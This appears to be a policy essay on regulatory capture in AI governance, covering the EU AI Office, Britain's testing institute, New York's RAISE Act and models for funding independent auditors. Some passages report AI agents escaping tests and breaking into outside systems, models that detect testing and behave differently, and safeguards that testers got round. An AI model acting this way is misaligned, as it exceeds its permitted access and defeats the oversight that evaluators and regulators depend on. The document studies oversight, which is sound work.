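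The drafting of the EU's code on AI models comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most of the events in Washington in 2026. The companies acted deliberately, the text changed in their favor, and the AI Act provides a standard of the public interest that critics can argue about. Members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law they had agreed (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)).

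The evidence does not show that the companies caused the change. The chairs may have decided for themselves that discrimination did not belong on a list of catastrophic risks such as nuclear accidents, and the Commission was already trying to cut regulation to improve competitiveness. The law also still covers discrimination, since the Commission's notice on enforcement lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

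The companies could also refuse to sign. A voluntary code without the largest developers would have embarrassed the Commission, and one participant from civil society expected the drafters to concede just enough to get signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) add in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies saw the latest version of the text when others could not. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission and knew it well, but the article is an opinion piece. He and Oueslati urged the Commission to resist the pressure, since it could adopt the code, or a stricter version, without the companies' signatures. By early 2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

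The American government also pressed the Commission, sending a letter through its mission to the EU in April 2025 that objected to the code. A company can therefore lobby its own government to lobby a foreign regulator, and fixed terms or a protected budget in Brussels would do little to prevent that.

Members of the European Parliament wanted a stricter code but had no vote on its text, which supports the view that distance from elected politicians helps industry. In Washington, however, the White House weakened the testing plan after companies complained, so industry benefited from closeness to politicians.

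### Consultants and an envoy

The Commission hired three outside bodies to help run the drafting. Wavestone, a French consultancy, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. The third was a Brussels think tank whose corporate members included Google and Meta. According to insiders, the three organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Whoever summarises 1,000 people's comments has some control over which ones the drafters notice.

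The campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, about the two consultancies' ties (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, an academic expert on conflicts of interest, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict but could be a political problem.

In September 2026 the Ombudsman also opened an inquiry into the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's AI envoy. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large interests in AI, and sits on the board of a company that supplies power to data centres (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). He does not run the AI Office, and the inquiry has not reported. The Ombudsman cannot overturn an appointment, but the Ombudsman's inquiries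 make the Commission explain itself in public, much as the auditors' report did at the European Food Safety Authority.

### The first inquiries

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not grasp its importance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems.

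Regulators learned of these events because the companies investigated themselves and published what they found. If OpenAI's audit had missed the problem, the AI Office would have had little reason to ask about it. This makes regulators more dependent on companies for information than they were in the Boeing case, where employees knew about the dangerous simulator test and kept quiet.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, its first use of the new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to the providers of the world's most advanced models. They covered model security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the models' use.

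Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The office refused to accept the companies' own documents, which a captured regulator would not normally do. But a request is easy to make, and the office has not yet fined anybody under these rules.

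The companies also have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think they fall outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the office may have no authority over a model that escapes from a laboratory before it goes on sale, although it can demand to see models already on sale.

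Politics could also affect decisions on AI fines. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a competition law. The Commission, which decides on AI fines, also handles EU trade policy. An independent AI agency would at least not have to weigh a fine against a tariff on European exports.

### Britain's testing institute

The UK government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can rename, merge or close it without asking Parliament. The department also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day as the institute's new name.

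The UK AI Safety Institute has no regulatory powers, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that its American and Japanese counterparts have none either. The UK institute tests models, often before release, with their developers' agreement. The paper put its funding at £100 million until 2030, compared with $10 million for the American institute in 2024/25, and said it employed some of the world's best AI safety experts.

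The UK's AI Security Institute has published results that developers might have preferred to keep private. In late 2024 it released tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models, which it had run with its American counterpart before the models launched. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined. Finding this required technical skill, and a captured regulator would probably not have published it.

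Britain still depends on developers for access to their models. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent said that developers had promised the UK early access for testing and then not given it. That is one anonymous opinion, and the joint tests of 2024 show that some companies did give access. But an institute that relies on permission has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that give it, as the New York Fed's supervisors did with Goldman Sachs. A developer that disliked a published finding could legally delay access to its next model or provide it only a few days before release.

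The institute also recruits from the firms it tests. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung at OpenAI. The institute could not do its work without such people, and pay is the usual obstacle to hiring them. Araujo and colleagues report critics' concern that a close relationship with industry, though productive, could affect such institutes' impartiality. The risk that staff will trade favours for later jobs is lower than at the US patent office, because the institute can give a developer only a good report. The shared outlook that Kwak describes is a likelier problem, and a ban on later jobs would not prevent it.

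In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) treats a company as accountable when someone can see what it does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. The British institute can see part of what a company does and ask it for a justification, but only ministers and Parliament could impose consequences, and they would need a new law.

### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

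The act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to the bill's text, published by the New York State Senate, the office reports to the department's superintendent. The governor appoints the superintendent with the state senate's consent and can dismiss him or her. The office is therefore hardly insulated from the governor, whom New Yorkers elect every four years. As with electricity prices in other states, voters who choose a governor based on taxes and housing will seldom consider who supervises AI developers.

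Large developers each pay a proportional share of a levy that funds the office, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Banks already fund the department in a similar way. A developer cannot switch regulators to avoid the levy unless it stops doing business in New York, but the law covers so few companies that one or two could end up paying much of the budget.

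The New York office can write rules, which gives it more power than the UK institute, and it will publish annual reports from 2028. It will learn about models mainly from what developers write. Even if a company files a careful plan and an honest incident report, the office still depends on the company to notice the incident. The department has long experience of examining banks, but not of testing AI models. To test them, it would have to hire from the same small group of people that the developers and the UK institute recruit from.

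New York divides enforcement, much as Barkow recommends. The office enforces some duties, and the state's attorney general can sue over others (Davis Polk). New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a company that had won over the governor would still face an official who doesn't depend on the governor for the job.

The penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments, which she signed in March 2026. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's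 law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The lower fines suited the developers, but companies of every kind and many governors prefer similar state laws to different ones. The episode fits Stigler's view that industries look for relief from politicians, though it does not prove that anyone obtained it.

### Audits and licensed verifiers

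Several American states are trying to add a separate check by using private evaluators. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit of their catastrophic risks every year from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the law with other state and federal plans.

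| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Requires annual audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Lets the state approve verification bodies; no company has to use one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Tries out up to five approved verifiers |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Would require an assessment every six months by federally licensed verifiers |

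Only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but does not give any authority the job of approving them, so developers will probably choose their own auditors within those limits. California has an agency to approve verifiers but does not require developers to hire one. Combining Illinois's audit requirement with California's approval process would make a reasonable system.

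Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification, because those that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. This may bring verifiers customers, but those companies will want a verifier that is likely to pass them.

A developer that helps to choose the threshold for government action can limit what even an independent, honest verifier is able to report. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. Under it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe killing at least 50 people or costing at least $1 billion. Anthropic might sincerely think this threshold is right, and governments do reserve emergency powers for emergencies. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine everyday harms as well, such as those from AI systems that screen job applicants. They belong to organisations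 that do evaluations, so a wider remit would also bring them work.

Kalkar and colleagues cite other researchers who found that evaluators and developers' employees share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, and who fear a "monoculture". In September 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with Accenture to build an evaluation business. Accenture also owns Intellera, one of the consultancies that helped the Commission with the code of practice. The Accenture group could thus help to write the rules, sell AI services and check compliance, although nobody has suggested that it has misused any of these roles.

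### Who pays the evaluator

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. An audit firm with four developers as clients, each paying $5 million a year, would lose a quarter of its income if one left over a harsh report. If the same $20 million went into a common fund that assigned five audit firms to developers by lot, each firm could expect about $4 million a year, whatever it wrote in its last report.

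The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a fund of this kind, run by a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide who audits whom. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the paper, favour private auditors under federal supervision partly because *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it harder for a government agency to stay neutral.

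Good evidence for the idea comes from another field. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring pollution is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model is safe.

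The American proposal has two weak points. Its fees are optional, so a developer that received a strict auditor could leave the scheme, though a law like Illinois's could make membership compulsory. The pool also shifts the risk of capture from the auditors to the fund's administrator, who decides which firms stay on the list. Industry might find one administrator easier to influence than fifty auditors, and if the clearinghouse is a federal agency, the president can probably dismiss its head. Publishing the assignment rules and using a lottery to apply them would leave the administrator less to decide.

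### Information a firm can cut off

Independent funding does not help evaluators who cannot get the information they need. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited what outside evaluators learn about their models and given them very little time to work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. The promise was an improvement, but it was voluntary, and disputes about what the evaluators may publish began almost immediately.

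Even complete access to a model may not be enough to evaluate it. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and that access to their internal workings and training records does not solve this. Evaluators need to talk to employees who have watched a model misbehave in daily use, because they may know things that no test would reveal.

Even a public auditor can fail to get the records it needs, as happened in Michigan with an older kind of software. The state's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. According to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite, the agency did not give the state's auditor general credible, complete or timely data when asked, which held back later audits. Paying auditors from a common fund would not have helped, because the auditor was already a public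 office.

The EU's AI Office no longer depends on developers' goodwill as private evaluators of AI models do. Since August it has been able to demand documents under threat of a fine, and it has a confidential channel for people who work with developers. Demanding documents would not help much if the records did not exist, nor would the channel if employees did not trust the office to protect them.

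Kalkar and colleagues suggest how a law could give private evaluators something similar. Before starting, an evaluator would list the information it needed, and a public body would decide whether the request was proportionate. If the company refused, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The final report would list what the evaluator had been unable to see, and the evaluator could give a verdict of "insufficient evidence", so a company would gain nothing by withholding records.
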